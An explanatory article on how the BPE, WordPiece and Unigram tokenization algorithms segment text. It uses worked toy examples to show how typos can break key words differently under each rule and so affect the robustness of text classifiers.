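# How the choice of subword tokenization algorithm (BPE, WordPiece or Unigram) affects the robustness of text classifiers

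## What happens to text before a classifier reads it?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, complaint or praise, harmful or harmless. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which compute with numbers, so a separate program called the tokenizer converts the text first. It cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the network each token's ID, a whole number. The sequence of tokens for a given string is called its segmentation.

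Three algorithms do nearly all subword tokenization. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) applies a learned list of merges, WordPiece takes the longest matching vocabulary entry from the left, and Unigram picks the segmentation with the highest probability. They often split the same word in different places. The classifier receives only the resulting pieces, so a typo that a human reader would skim over can produce pieces that were rare in its training data. A classifier is robust if its label stays the same when a text's spelling changes but its meaning does not.

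Few people choose a tokenizer with robustness in mind. In *TokSuite*, a study of how tokenizers affect language models, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often treat the tokenizer as an afterthought and reuse an existing one. People who pick a classifier usually get its tokenizer too.

### Why tokenizers cut words into pieces

Hugging Face's *Tokenizers*, a course chapter from the company that maintains the widely used Transformers software library, describes the problems with splitting text into whole words. English has more than 500,000 words, and each would need its own ID. "Dog" and "dogs" would get unrelated IDs, so the model would start out with no sign that they are related. Every word outside the list would become the same "unknown" token, and its content would be lost. Splitting text into single letters avoids these problems, but a letter means little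 by itself, and a word that was one token can become ten or more.

Subword tokenizers compromise by keeping frequent words whole and building rare ones from smaller pieces, so "annoyingly" might become "annoying" and "ly". Even a simple word like "dogs" involves a trade-off. Altıntaş and colleagues explain that a model given "dog" and "s" can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine the two tokens, while a model given the single token "dogs" has the animal and the plural represented together.

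Which strings are frequent depends on the text the tokenizer learned its vocabulary from. The typo "teh" is common enough on web pages that a tokenizer trained on them may have a token for it, but a tokenizer trained on carefully edited text rarely would. The same typo can therefore reach one classifier as a single token and another in pieces, even if both use the same algorithm.

### One sentence, from letters to label

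In Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a small sentiment classifier labels the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a compressed relative of Google's language model BERT, and its tokenizer is WordPiece. The sentence goes through these forms before the network sees it:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Normalization | i've been waiting for a huggingface course my whole life. |
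| Pre-tokenization | i / ' / ve / been / waiting / for / a / huggingface / course / my / whole / life / . |
| Segmentation | i / ' / ve / been / waiting / for / a / hugging / ##face / course / my / whole / life / . |
| IDs (16 in all, some left out here) | 101, 1045 (i), 1005 ('), …, 17662 (hugging), 12172 (##face), …, 1012 (.), 102 |

Normalization standardizes the characters, for example by lowercasing them and stripping accents. In Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, the lowercase version of BERT turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". Normalization can also replace some styled letters with plain ones, which makes it a possible defense against attacks that use them. The Llama tokenizer in the current Transformers library does no normalization, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). Typing a message in capitals therefore makes no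 difference to the lowercase BERT but may change most of the tokens that a Llama model gets.

Pre-tokenization is the first rough split. BERT's tokenizer splits at spaces and punctuation, which gives 13 pieces here. Tokenizers differ at this step too. Given "Hello, how are you?" with an accidental second space before "you", BERT's tokenizer separates the comma from "Hello" and drops the extra space. GPT-2's tokenizer also separates the comma but keeps the extra space as its own piece. T5's tokenizer splits only at spaces, so the segmentation rule receives "Hello," as one unit. Most tokenizers never form a token across these first boundaries, so even a pair as common as "New York" cannot become a single token in them, as Altıntaş and colleagues note.

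The tokenizer applies the segmentation rule only at this stage. Twelve of the 13 pieces are already in the vocabulary. "Huggingface" is not, so WordPiece splits it into "hugging" and "##face", which makes 14 tokens. The tokenizer then adds start and end markers (IDs 101 and 102), so the network receives 16 numbers.

An ID is just a row number in a table in the network's first layer. The table holds one learned vector per token, called an embedding, which has 768 entries in this model. The spelling is lost at this point. The row for "hugging" holds values learned in training, and nothing in it records that the word has seven letters or that it resembles "huging". If an edit changes the segmentation, the network looks up different rows before it processes any context.

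That machinery is the encoder, a stack of layers that repeatedly adjusts each vector in the light of the others, so that the vector for "##face" comes to reflect the "hugging" before it. A last small component, the classification head, reduces the result to one raw score per label: −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. For "positive" the share is

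e^1.6123 / (e^1.6123 + e^−1.5607) ≈ 0.96,

and the classifier outputs "positive".

Hugging Face stresses that all preprocessing must exactly match what was used in the model's original training. The network uses each token's ID to look up a vector. With another model's vocabulary, ID 17662 would stand for some unrelated string, but the network would still fetch the vector for "hugging". Developers therefore can't simply swap a more robust tokenizer into a trained classifier.

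### How a token shows where a word begins

Cutting creates a bookkeeping problem, because "face" as a word and "face" as the tail of "huggingface" ought to be different tokens. Tokenizers solve it with a word-boundary marker, and there are three common conventions. In the course notebook *Tokenization*, the sentence "Ocean temperature anomalies in 2025 were higher than expected." passes through four tokenizers. This is what becomes of "anomalies":

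| Model | Tokens | IDs | Meaning of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (lowercase) | an / ##oma / ##lies | 2019, 9626, 11983 | ## = this piece continues a word |
| RoBERTa | Ġanomalies | 36071 | Ġ = a space comes before |
| GPT-2 | Ġanomalies | 35907 | Ġ = a space comes before |
| XLM-RoBERTa | ▁anomali / es | 190312, 90 | ▁ = a space comes before |

BERT's tokenizer marks the pieces that continue a word with "##", whereas the other models' tokenizers mark the piece that starts one. The first piece of "anomalies" in BERT therefore has no marker and is the same token as the article "an", with the same ID and the same embedding. The encoder has to rely on the "##oma" that follows to distinguish it from the article. The last piece, "##lies", is marked, so it is a different token from the word "lies".

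RoBERTa and GPT-2 make identical cuts throughout this sentence and still assign different IDs, since the numbering of a vocabulary is arbitrary.

Under the Ġ convention, the first word of a text gets no marker because no space precedes it, as with "Ocean" in the notebook. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa* shows that in the first version of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, "Hello" has ID 31414 at the very start of a text and ID 20920 after a space. The model learned a separate embedding for each. Users can tell the tokenizer to add a space at the start, but Hugging Face warns that performance may drop because the model was not trained on text in that form. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer adds the space by default, and BERT's discards spaces altogether. A stray space at the front of a message therefore changes the input for one family of classifiers but not for another.

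### Which classifiers use which tokenizer

A great deal of everyday text classification still runs on BERT-type encoders. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), who built a modern successor called ModernBERT, describe such models as the workhorse of numerous production pipelines and say they balance performance and size well. The page for *ModernBERT-base* showed more than 4.7 million downloads in September 2026.

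| Model family | Algorithm | Marker | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DistilBERT (lowercase English) | WordPiece | ## | 30,522 |
| RoBERTa | BPE, on bytes | Ġ | 50,265 |
| DeBERTa, first version | BPE, on bytes | Ġ | 50,265 |
| DeBERTa-v2 and v3 | Unigram | ▁ | about 128,000 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Unigram | ▁ | 250,002 |
| ModernBERT | BPE, on bytes | Ġ | 50,368 |
| Classifiers built on Llama 3, gpt-oss or Gemma 3 | BPE | Ġ or ▁ | about 128,000, 201,000 and 262,000 |

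A byte-level tokenizer starts from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of from letters, so it can represent any character and never needs the unknown token. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* reports that GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens comes from 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special token.

The last row covers classifiers that developers make by fine-tuning or prompting a large language model to output labels. These classifiers normally inherit the language model's tokenizer. According to Hugging Face, Llama, Gemma, Qwen2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b all use BPE. Newer classifiers, whether built on ModernBERT or a large language model, therefore mostly use BPE.

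SentencePiece, a common label in model documentation, is a software library that can run either BPE or Unigram on raw text, with ▁ in place of each space. Hugging Face's description of the XLM-RoBERTa tokenizer as "SentencePiece based" therefore leaves the algorithm open. The ▁ marker doesn't identify the algorithm either, since the Llama tokenizer that Hugging Face describes uses it with BPE. The stored vocabulary can help. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2* mentions only a "SentencePiece-based tokenizer", but the Hugging Face reference entry describes the vocabulary as a list of pieces with a score for each, which is what Unigram needs, and the Transformers library runs the tokenizer as Unigram.

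DeBERTa changed its algorithm between versions, but the second version also has a vocabulary two and a half times as large and an extra layer in the network. The other models in the table also differ in more than their algorithm. For example, XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary is eight times as large as BERT's, and PyText's *XLM-RoBERTa* lists 100 languages in that model's training data. A larger vocabulary has room for more rare words as single tokens, whatever the algorithm. If one of these models turns out to be more fragile than another, the algorithm is therefore only one of several possible causes.

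### How to count the errors

Suppose a company uses a classifier to find complaints in its mail. Of 20 messages, 10 are complaints. The classifier flags 8 of the complaints and, by mistake, 2 of the other messages. The 2 complaints it misses are false negatives, meaning texts that belong to the class the classifier looks for but that it does not flag.

Now suppose someone adds one typing error to each of the 16 messages the classifier got right. Three complaints lose their flag, which raises the number of false negatives from 2 to 5, and one thank-you note is wrongly flagged. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes after the edit, here 4 out of 16, or 25%. The term comes from security research, but the errors may be accidental.

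The two measures can diverge because the attack success rate leaves out the 4 messages that the classifier got wrong from the start, so a poor classifier can still have a low rate. The rate also combines label changes in both directions. Among the complaints alone, 3 of 8 labels changed (37.5%), which is the relevant figure for a company worried about missing complaints.

A typing error in "the" may not affect the classifier's decision. But many decisions depend largely on a single key word, such as "broken" in a complaint about a delivery, and an error there may remove the only piece the classifier relied on.

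Some of these errors are specific to one model. If a classifier mislabels sarcastic reviews because its training data had few of them, another classifier with better data may label them correctly. A structural weakness, by contrast, is an error caused by how the tokenizer splits the input, so it recurs across models that share the segmentation rule. For example, RoBERTa and GPT-2 share a segmentation rule, so a typo that breaks a key word into meaningless pieces for one will very likely do the same for the other, however different their training was.

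There is decent evidence that tokenizers cause errors of this kind. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, and varied only the tokenizer. The models differed in how well they handled altered text. This pattern persisted across model sizes, so the team concluded that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than parameter count or length of training. However, they tested the models on multiple-choice questions, not message classification. They also used existing tokenizers that differed in vocabulary and preprocessing as well as algorithm, so the study doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

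## How do BPE, WordPiece and Unigram decide where to split a word?

Every subword tokenizer uses two procedures. Before the classifier is trained, a training procedure chooses a vocabulary from a large body of text. A segmentation rule then uses that vocabulary to split each new text. BPE and WordPiece build their vocabularies in much the same way but split new words by quite different rules. Tutorials often hide this difference by treating the two procedures as one.

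| Algorithm | How it builds the vocabulary | What it stores | How it cuts a new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | Repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair | Tokens and an ordered list of merges | Applies the merges by rank |
| WordPiece | Repeatedly merges the pair with the highest score | Tokens only | Takes the longest token from the left, then repeats |
| Unigram | Starts with too many tokens and removes the least useful | Tokens and a probability for each | Picks the segmentation with the highest product of probabilities |

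The training examples below use a tiny corpus from Hugging Face's documentation. It contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times.

### BPE: merging frequent pairs

Byte-pair encoding started out in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text so that a translation program could handle words missing from its vocabulary. Training starts from single characters (or bytes, in the byte-level version). The algorithm counts every pair of neighboring pieces, merges the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and counts again. The number of merges is the only setting. On the tiny corpus, the first four merges are:

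| Merge | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | h/u/g, p/u/g, p/u/n, b/u/n, h/u/g/s |
| 1. u + g | 20 | h/ug, p/ug, p/u/n, b/u/n, h/ug/s |
| 2. u + n | 16 | h/ug, p/ug, p/un, b/un, h/ug/s |
| 3. h + ug | 15 | hug, p/ug, p/un, b/un, hug/s |
| 4. p + un | 12 | hug, p/ug, pun, b/un, hug/s |

At the start, the pair "p" and "u" occurs 17 times, more often than "u" and "n". The first merge joins the "u" in "pug" to the "g", which leaves only the 12 occurrences of "p" and "u" in "pun", so BPE merges "u" and "n" next. Each merge changes the counts for all later ones, and BPE never undoes a merge.

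The vocabulary now contains the seven letters and the four merged strings, 11 entries in total. It keeps "un" even though "un" is now a separate piece only in "bun". In a full-sized vocabulary, some of these intermediate strings no longer appear as separate pieces anywhere in the training text. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which their tokenizer created while building "safeguard" and which occurred only in that word.

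The order of a BPE tokenizer's merges reflects the text it was trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this order to infer what companies had trained their tokenizers on. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, a semicolon followed by a line break is merge number 52, which suggests that the training text included a lot of program code. The paper estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99% English, and GPT-3.5's on text that was about 60% code. Two BPE tokenizers trained on different text can therefore rank their merges differently and split the same English word in different places.

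### BPE does not read from left to right

To split a new word, BPE breaks it into characters and then applies its learned merges. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) specifies exactly how two widely used implementations do this. At each step, the tokenizer applies the highest-ranked merge available anywhere in the text, so the common description of BPE as a left-to-right scan is wrong. Position matters only when the pair to be merged occurs more than once, in which case the tokenizer merges the leftmost occurrence first. For example, given the merge m + m, "hmmm" becomes h/mm/m, not h/m/mm.

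The difference can change the result. Suppose a tokenizer has learned three merges in this order:

1. o + n
2. t + o
3. n + e

For the word "tone", BPE applies the top-ranked merge first, joining the "o" and "n" in the middle of the word, and gets t/on/e. Neither of the other merges, "to" and "ne", can then apply, because "o" and "n" are no longer separate tokens. A left-to-right scan with the same vocabulary and merges would give to/ne, which has no token in common with the BPE split.

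This also means that BPE cannot tokenize the start of a word without looking ahead. With these merges, "to" is a single token, but "ton" is split into t/on. Berglund and van der Merwe proved that a left-to-right procedure can still reproduce BPE exactly if it looks far enough ahead. It is enough to look ahead by the number of merges times the length of the longest string that a merge produces, which for GPT-2's 50,000 merges is well over 100,000 characters. They consider this bound very loose for realistic vocabularies, and in most tokenizers pre-tokenization keeps any effect within the word.

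Berglund and van der Merwe also compared the two implementations. SentencePiece searches for the best merge again after every single merge, while Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer applies the chosen merge everywhere in the text before searching for the next. The results can differ only if the merge list ranks a merge above the merges that build its parts, and BPE training never produces such a list. The choice of implementation therefore makes no difference to this step for a classifier with a normally trained tokenizer.

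BPE's merges often split unfamiliar words sensibly. Sennrich and colleagues trained a toy tokenizer on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and it split "lower", which was not in the training data, into "low" and "er". BPE produced "er" because those letters were frequent at the ends of words, not because it has any rule about suffixes.

### WordPiece: merging surprising pairs

WordPiece training also starts from letters and merges pairs. Instead of the raw count it uses a score, which Hugging Face documents as

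score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b)).

The division penalizes pairs whose parts are common everywhere. A pair scores highly if its parts rarely occur without each other.

On the tiny corpus, "u" and "g" stand together 20 times, but "u" occurs 36 times and "g" 20 times, so the score is 20 / (36 × 20) ≈ 0.028. "G" and "s" stand together only 5 times, in "hugs". Since "s" occurs nowhere else, their score is 5 / (20 × 5) = 0.05, and they merge first. The next steps go like this:

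| Merge | Score | Best competing score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. g + s | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 2. h + u | 0.028 | 0.028 (every other pair ties) |
| 3. hu + gs | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| 4. hu + g | 0.067 | 0.048 |

In the second step all the remaining pairs have the same score, so the table lists the merge of the pair that comes first in the corpus. After four merges WordPiece has added "gs", "hu", "hugs" and "hug", whereas BPE has added "ug", "un", "hug" and "pun". WordPiece has given "hugs" its own token although the word occurs only 5 times, while "pun", the most frequent word in the corpus, is still split into three pieces. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, so common words would get their own tokens under either algorithm, and the differences appear among the rarer words and the fragments.

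Choosing merges by this score is not the same as maximizing the likelihood of the training data, although Hugging Face explains the score that way and Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, treats WordPiece as a variant of BPE that uses likelihood instead of frequency. If each token's probability is its share of all tokens, recalculated after each possible first merge, then merging "u" and "g" raises the log-likelihood of the corpus by about 28, while merging "g" and "s" raises it by only about 9. A trainer that maximized likelihood directly would therefore start with the same merge as BPE. Two tokenizers called WordPiece may thus have learned their vocabularies differently.

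### WordPiece: the longest match from the left

After training, WordPiece splits new words using only its vocabulary, without the scores or the order of the merges. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the rest. In the sentiment classifier described earlier, "huggingface" became "hugging" and "##face" because "hugging" was the longest entry that matched the start of the word, and "##face" matched everything that was left.

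WordPiece applies this rule from left to right. With the vocabulary from the "tone" example, it would take "to" and then "ne", whereas BPE produced t/on/e.

The rule is also greedy, meaning that it never changes an earlier choice. BERT's tokenizer split "anomalies" into "an", "##oma" and "##lies". Its vocabulary must therefore have no entry for "ano", "anom" or any longer beginning of the word, so the first piece was "an" and the next had to start at the "o". A different first piece might have led to better pieces later, but WordPiece doesn't compare alternative splits.

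If BERT's tokenizer reaches a character in a word that no vocabulary entry covers, it replaces the whole word with a single unknown token, even if it has already matched the first few letters. This mostly happens with unusual symbols, because the vocabulary includes ordinary letters as separate entries. One such symbol can therefore remove an entire key word from a classifier's input.

### Unigram: starting large and cutting back

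One vocabulary usually allows many segmentations of the same text. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", including Hell/o/world, H/ello/world and He/llo/world. Kudo designed Unigram to give each segmentation a probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens as if they occurred independently.

Training has to find both the tokens and their probabilities. It starts with a seed vocabulary much larger than the final one, containing all the characters and many frequent strings. For the tiny corpus, suppose the seed vocabulary is the seven letters plus "hug", "ug", "un" and "pu".

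There is a circular problem here. The probabilities depend on how often each token is used, and that depends on how the words are cut, which depends on the probabilities. Unigram gets around it with expectation-maximization (EM), a method that starts with a rough guess and improves it in rounds. A simple first guess makes each probability proportional to the number of times the string occurs. The 11 strings occur 181 times in total, so "hug", with 15 occurrences, starts at 15/181 ≈ 0.083. The word "hug" then has three segmentations:

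| Segmentation | Probability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| hug | 0.083 | 88% |
| h/ug | 0.0092 | 10% |
| h/u/g | 0.0018 | 2% |

Instead of choosing one of them, EM divides the credit according to the shares. The 10 occurrences of the word "hug" add about 8.8 to the count of the token "hug" and about 1 to the count of "ug". After doing this for every word, EM turns the new counts into new probabilities and starts the next round. This is what happens to the four candidates:

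| Candidate | Occurrences | Count after round 1 | Count after round 2 | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hug | 15 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 118 |
| un | 16 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 92 |
| ug | 20 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 27 |
| pu | 17 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 0 |

"Ug" starts with the most occurrences and ends with the lowest count, because "hug" takes over most of its work. 

Unigram uses the last column to choose which tokens to remove. It shows how much the log-likelihood of the corpus would fall if each use of the token were replaced with the next-best segmentation of the same letters. Removing "pu" would not lower the log-likelihood, because the words that contain it, "pug" and "pun", are best split as p/ug and p/un. Unigram removes the tokens with the smallest falls, runs EM again on the rest, and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. Kudo's version keeps about 80% of the tokens each time and never removes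 single characters, so that any word made of known characters can still be split.

The loss is only an estimate. The value of 27 for "ug" assumes that "pug" would be split into p/u/g, but if "pu" is still in the vocabulary, pu/g is also possible and the loss would be only about 4. Land and Pinter (2025) point out in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* that the calculation treats each token separately and so misses such alternatives.

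Land and Pinter also warn that online tutorials often simplify Unigram until they are wrong. Some scholarly accounts are imprecise too. *Between words and characters* (2021), a survey of the field's history, describes pruning as dropping the least probable tokens, which in the example would remove "ug" and keep the useless "pu". According to Land and Pinter, SentencePiece first prunes the tokens whose removal is estimated to reduce the likelihood of the training text least. Only when the vocabulary is about 10% above its target size does it remove the least probable tokens. SentencePiece runs two rounds of EM before each pruning step. Land and Pinter tried one to five rounds and found no consistent difference.

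### Unigram: finding the most probable segmentation

To cut a new word, Unigram has to find the segmentation with the highest product. A word of n letters can be cut in 2^(n−1) ways, which is 8 for a four-letter word but more than 16,000 for a word of 15 letters. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. It works with logarithms, so that products become sums, and fills in one value for each position in the word:

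best(j) = max over i < j of [ best(i) + log p(x[i:j]) ], with best(0) = 0.

Here x[i:j] is the string between positions i and j, and only strings in the vocabulary are considered. The best segmentation of the first j letters consists of a last token and the best segmentation of the letters before it. The algorithm stores the best last token for each position, then recovers the full segmentation by working backwards from the end of the word.

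Unigram scores a split by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each additional token multiplies the score by a number below one, so Unigram tends to choose a few long tokens over many short ones. If a long token is rare enough, though, Unigram can choose two common short ones instead. WordPiece always takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches at the current position, however rare it was in training.

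Unigram can also choose less probable segmentations at random during a classifier's training, which is why Kudo wanted segmentations to have probabilities. In normal use it returns the most probable segmentation, so a word always gets the same tokens, as with BPE and WordPiece.

### Similar lengths, different cuts

The algorithms differ little in the number of tokens they need for a text, which is the usual measure for comparing them. Land and Pinter trained tokenizers with about 32,000 entries on text in six languages. Unigram needed 54.0 million tokens for the text and BPE needed 53.8 million. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) compares all three algorithms on a related measure, the size of a web text's token IDs after compression with gzip. The compressed IDs took 2.42 bits per character for Unigram, 2.44 for BPE and 2.50 for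 WordPiece.

Unigram splits English words between their meaningful parts more often than BPE does. Land and Pinter measured how many of these boundaries, such as the one between "annoying" and "ly", each tokenizer split at. Unigram scored 0.61 and BPE scored 0.19. With a vocabulary of 64,000 entries, the gap was wider, at 0.64 against 0.17.

In Kudo's translation experiments, Unigram and BPE gave almost the same translation quality when each sentence had one fixed segmentation. Quality improved only when Kudo trained with several segmentations per sentence. So although Unigram's pieces carry more meaning, the experiments don't show that this makes for better models. They used clean text, though, and provide little evidence about misspelled messages.

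### None of the three finds the best vocabulary

All three training procedures are heuristics that make one plausible choice after another, with no guarantee that the result is close to the best possible. There are mathematical reasons to think that no better general procedure exists.

*Tokenisation is NP-Complete* (Whittington, Bachmann and Pimentel, 2024) showed that finding the vocabulary that compresses a text into the fewest tokens is NP-complete. No fast solution is known for any NP-complete problem. Finding one would prove that P = NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false.

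That left open whether a fast algorithm could at least get close. *Tokenisation is not in APX* (Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues, November 2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best one. For example, no fast algorithm can guarantee at most twice as many tokens as necessary, or even a thousand times as many. The proof covers tokenizers that apply merges, as BPE does, and those that choose the best segmentation directly, as Unigram does. It also holds if the goal is a high likelihood instead of a small number of tokens.

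The proof for the second kind of tokenizer starts from a problem known to be hard, which is deciding whether some set of at most K strings can build every word in a given list. Kastreva and colleagues translate each instance of this problem into a text of zeros and ones, replacing every letter with a long, unique block. If such a set exists, a vocabulary with K additional entries can write the text in few tokens. Otherwise, every such vocabulary has to break up many of the blocks and needs far more tokens. The translation can make this gap as wide as one likes, so an algorithm that always came within a fixed factor of the best result could be used to distinguish the two cases and solve the original problem.

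The result has limited practical meaning because the proof relies on artificial texts that look nothing like English. Kastreva and colleagues note that current tokenizers come within about 1% of the best possible compression on natural language. They leave open whether the result extends to Unigram's exact training goal, which adds up the probabilities of all segmentations and not just the chosen one. WordPiece's longest-match rule belongs to neither of the two types they studied.

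A more basic limitation for robustness is that compression and likelihood measure how well a vocabulary fits the training text as written, not how a word's tokens change when someone misspells it. Even a perfect solution to the problem these proofs address could therefore leave a classifier vulnerable to misspellings.

### The word "help" under all three rules

A toy vocabulary shared by all three rules shows the effect of the rule alone. It ignores word-boundary markers and has these entries:

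| Token | Probability (for Unigram) |
|---|---|
| s | 0.05 |
| h, e, l, p | 0.04 each |
| he | 0.03 |
| she | 0.02 |
| lp | 0.002 |
| help | 0.01 |

The rest of the probability belongs to other entries that play no part here. BPE also needs a list of merges, which will be called merge order A:

1. h + e
2. s + he
3. l + p
4. he + lp

BPE starts by splitting "help" into h/e/l/p. The first merge gives he/l/p. The second doesn't apply, because there is no "s". The third gives he/lp, and the fourth joins the two halves into "help".

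WordPiece looks for the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word. "Help" is in the vocabulary and covers the whole word, so WordPiece stops after one step.

Unigram fills in its table from left to right, here with natural logarithms:

| Letters so far | Candidates | Best |
|---|---|---|
| h | h: −3.22 | −3.22 |
| he | he: −3.51; h/e: −6.44 | −3.51 |
| hel | he/l: −6.73 | −6.73 |
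| help | help: −4.61; he/lp: −9.72; he/l/p: −9.94 | −4.61 |

Unigram keeps "help" as a single token because its probability, 0.01, is about 167 times that of the next most probable split, he/lp (0.03 × 0.002 = 0.00006).

All three rules return the single token "help", so a classifier behind any of them would receive the same ID, but they do so under different conditions. BPE can produce "help" only after building both "he" and "lp". WordPiece requires only that "help" be in the vocabulary and that the match start at the right letter. Unigram requires "help" to be more probable than every combination of smaller pieces. Changing a single letter can break one of these conditions without affecting the others.

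## Why can one small edit break a word under one rule and not under another?

Suppose a support desk uses a classifier to spot requests for help, and three customers mistype the word. One hits a stray key first and writes "shelp". Another hits a stray key at the end and writes "helps". A third presses the "e" twice and writes "heelp". With the toy vocabulary from the last example, the three rules cut these strings as follows:

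| Typed | WordPiece | BPE, merge order A | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | help | help | help |
| shelp | she / lp | she / lp | s / help |
| helps | help / s | help / s | help / s |
| heelp | he / e / lp | he / e / lp | he / e / lp |

The results differ only for "shelp", where Unigram alone still finds the word.

### A stray letter in front

WordPiece starts at the "s" and takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches there. The vocabulary has no "shelp" or "shel", so WordPiece takes "she". The rest of the string, "lp", is also an entry. WordPiece can't match "help" because its "h" is already part of "she".

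BPE produces the same two pieces through a different sequence of steps. It starts with s/h/e/l/p, and its top-ranked merge, h + e, gives s/he/l/p. The next merge, s + he, could not apply to "help" because there was no "s", but it applies here and gives she/l/p. The merge l + p then gives she/lp. The last merge, he + lp, cannot apply because "he" is now part of "she".

Unigram compares complete segmentations. Its table for "shelp", again in natural logarithms, looks like this:

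| Letters so far | Candidates | Best |
|---|---|---|
| s | s: −3.00 | −3.00 |
| sh | s/h: −6.21 | −6.21 |
| she | she: −3.91; s/he: −6.50 | −3.91 |
| shel | she/l: −7.13 | −7.13 |
| shelp | s/help: −7.60; she/lp: −10.13; she/l/p: −10.35 | −7.60 |

After three letters, and still after four, the best segmentation begins with "she", as in WordPiece. The token "help" becomes possible only when the algorithm reaches the final "p". The algorithm then goes back to the score it stored for "s" and adds the score for "help". In plain probabilities, s/help has 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and she/lp has 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004, so the algorithm chooses s/help, which is 12.5 times as probable.

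Adding a letter to the front of a word doesn't by itself break the word. All three rules cut "phelp" into p/help, because no entry in the toy vocabulary joins the "p" to the letters after it. If the vocabulary also contained "ph", WordPiece would take it and produce ph/e/lp. BPE would still produce p/help as long as the merge p + h ranked below the four others, because "h" would already have joined "e". Unigram would also produce p/help, because ph/e/lp could only beat it if "ph" had a probability above 5, which is impossible.

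So WordPiece breaks the key word whenever a vocabulary entry, however rare, starts in the stray letters and runs into the word. BPE breaks it only if a merge across that boundary ranks high enough. A real vocabulary of 30,000 entries probably contains most common letter pairs, so many entries could break a word under WordPiece.

BPE and WordPiece also handle unknown characters differently. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses an example vocabulary that lacks the letter "t". Given "thug", BPE replaces only the "t" with the unknown token and merges the remaining letters into "hug". WordPiece would replace the entire word with the unknown token.

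### A stray letter behind

WordPiece does better when the edit is at the end of the word. It matches from the left, where "help" is still intact, so it loses the word only if a longer vocabulary entry also matches. BERT's tokenizer splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness". According to *Adv-BERT* (2020), a study of BERT's sensitivity to misspellings, it splits "robustnesss", with an extra "s", into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", keeping both original pieces.

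BPE has no such protection. If the toy tokenizer had also learned the merge p + s and ranked it above l + p, it would split "helps" into he/l/ps. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* gives an example where the two rules share a vocabulary. Longest match splits "hugs" into hug/s, but applying the merges in training order gives hu/gs, because "g" and "s" merged first. WordPiece keeps the familiar word "hug" whole in this case and the merge-based rule breaks it, the reverse of what could happen with "phelp".

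Bostrom and Durrett (2020) report in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* that BPE makes such merges with common English suffixes, attaching them to neighboring letters even when the resulting piece means nothing.

"Helps" is also an ordinary word, so a larger vocabulary would probably have a token for it. WordPiece would then keep "helps" whole, but Unigram would do so only if that token's probability exceeded 0.0005, the product for help/s. *MinGram* (2026), which proposes a simplified Unigram tokenizer, points out that standard Unigram can split even a common word into its root and "s" for this reason. Keeping "helps" whole is no disadvantage for a classifier if the word was frequent in its training data, but it is a problem if the classifier learned only what "help" means.

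### A change inside the word

None of the three rules can produce the token "help" from "heelp". The tokens must spell the input when joined, so "help" can be one of them only if its four letters appear next to each other in the text. The same is true when a letter is missing ("hlp"), wrong ("halp") or swapped with its neighbor ("hepl"). With a real vocabulary, the three rules may split such a misspelling into different fragments.

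The vocabulary matters more here than the rule. If the toy vocabulary had no entry for "help", all three rules would split the correctly spelled word into he/lp and "heelp" into he/e/lp, which keeps both original tokens. With "help" in the vocabulary, the correctly spelled word is a single token, and the typo removes it.

Altıntaş and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared tokenizers. Tokenizers that kept complete words as single tokens tended to be less robust to noise such as typos, because one wrong character could break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that used smaller pieces preserved more of the original segmentation.

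Unigram's tendency to learn whole words could count against it. *A Partition Cover Approach to Tokenization* (2025), which introduces a rival algorithm, compares the vocabularies that different algorithms learn from the same text. It reports that Unigram's vocabulary contained the highest proportion of whole words and BPE's the lowest, for all four collections of text and at every vocabulary size tried. Unigram can use a whole-word token when the word appears inside a longer string, but not when a typo falls in the middle of the word.

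### The order of the merges

The result for BPE depends on merge order A. Merge order B has the same four merges and therefore the same vocabulary:

1. h + e
2. l + p
3. he + lp
4. s + he

With merge order B, BPE takes "shelp" from s/he/l/p to s/he/lp and then to s/help. By the time it reaches the merge s + he, "he" is already part of "help". The result is the same as Unigram's.

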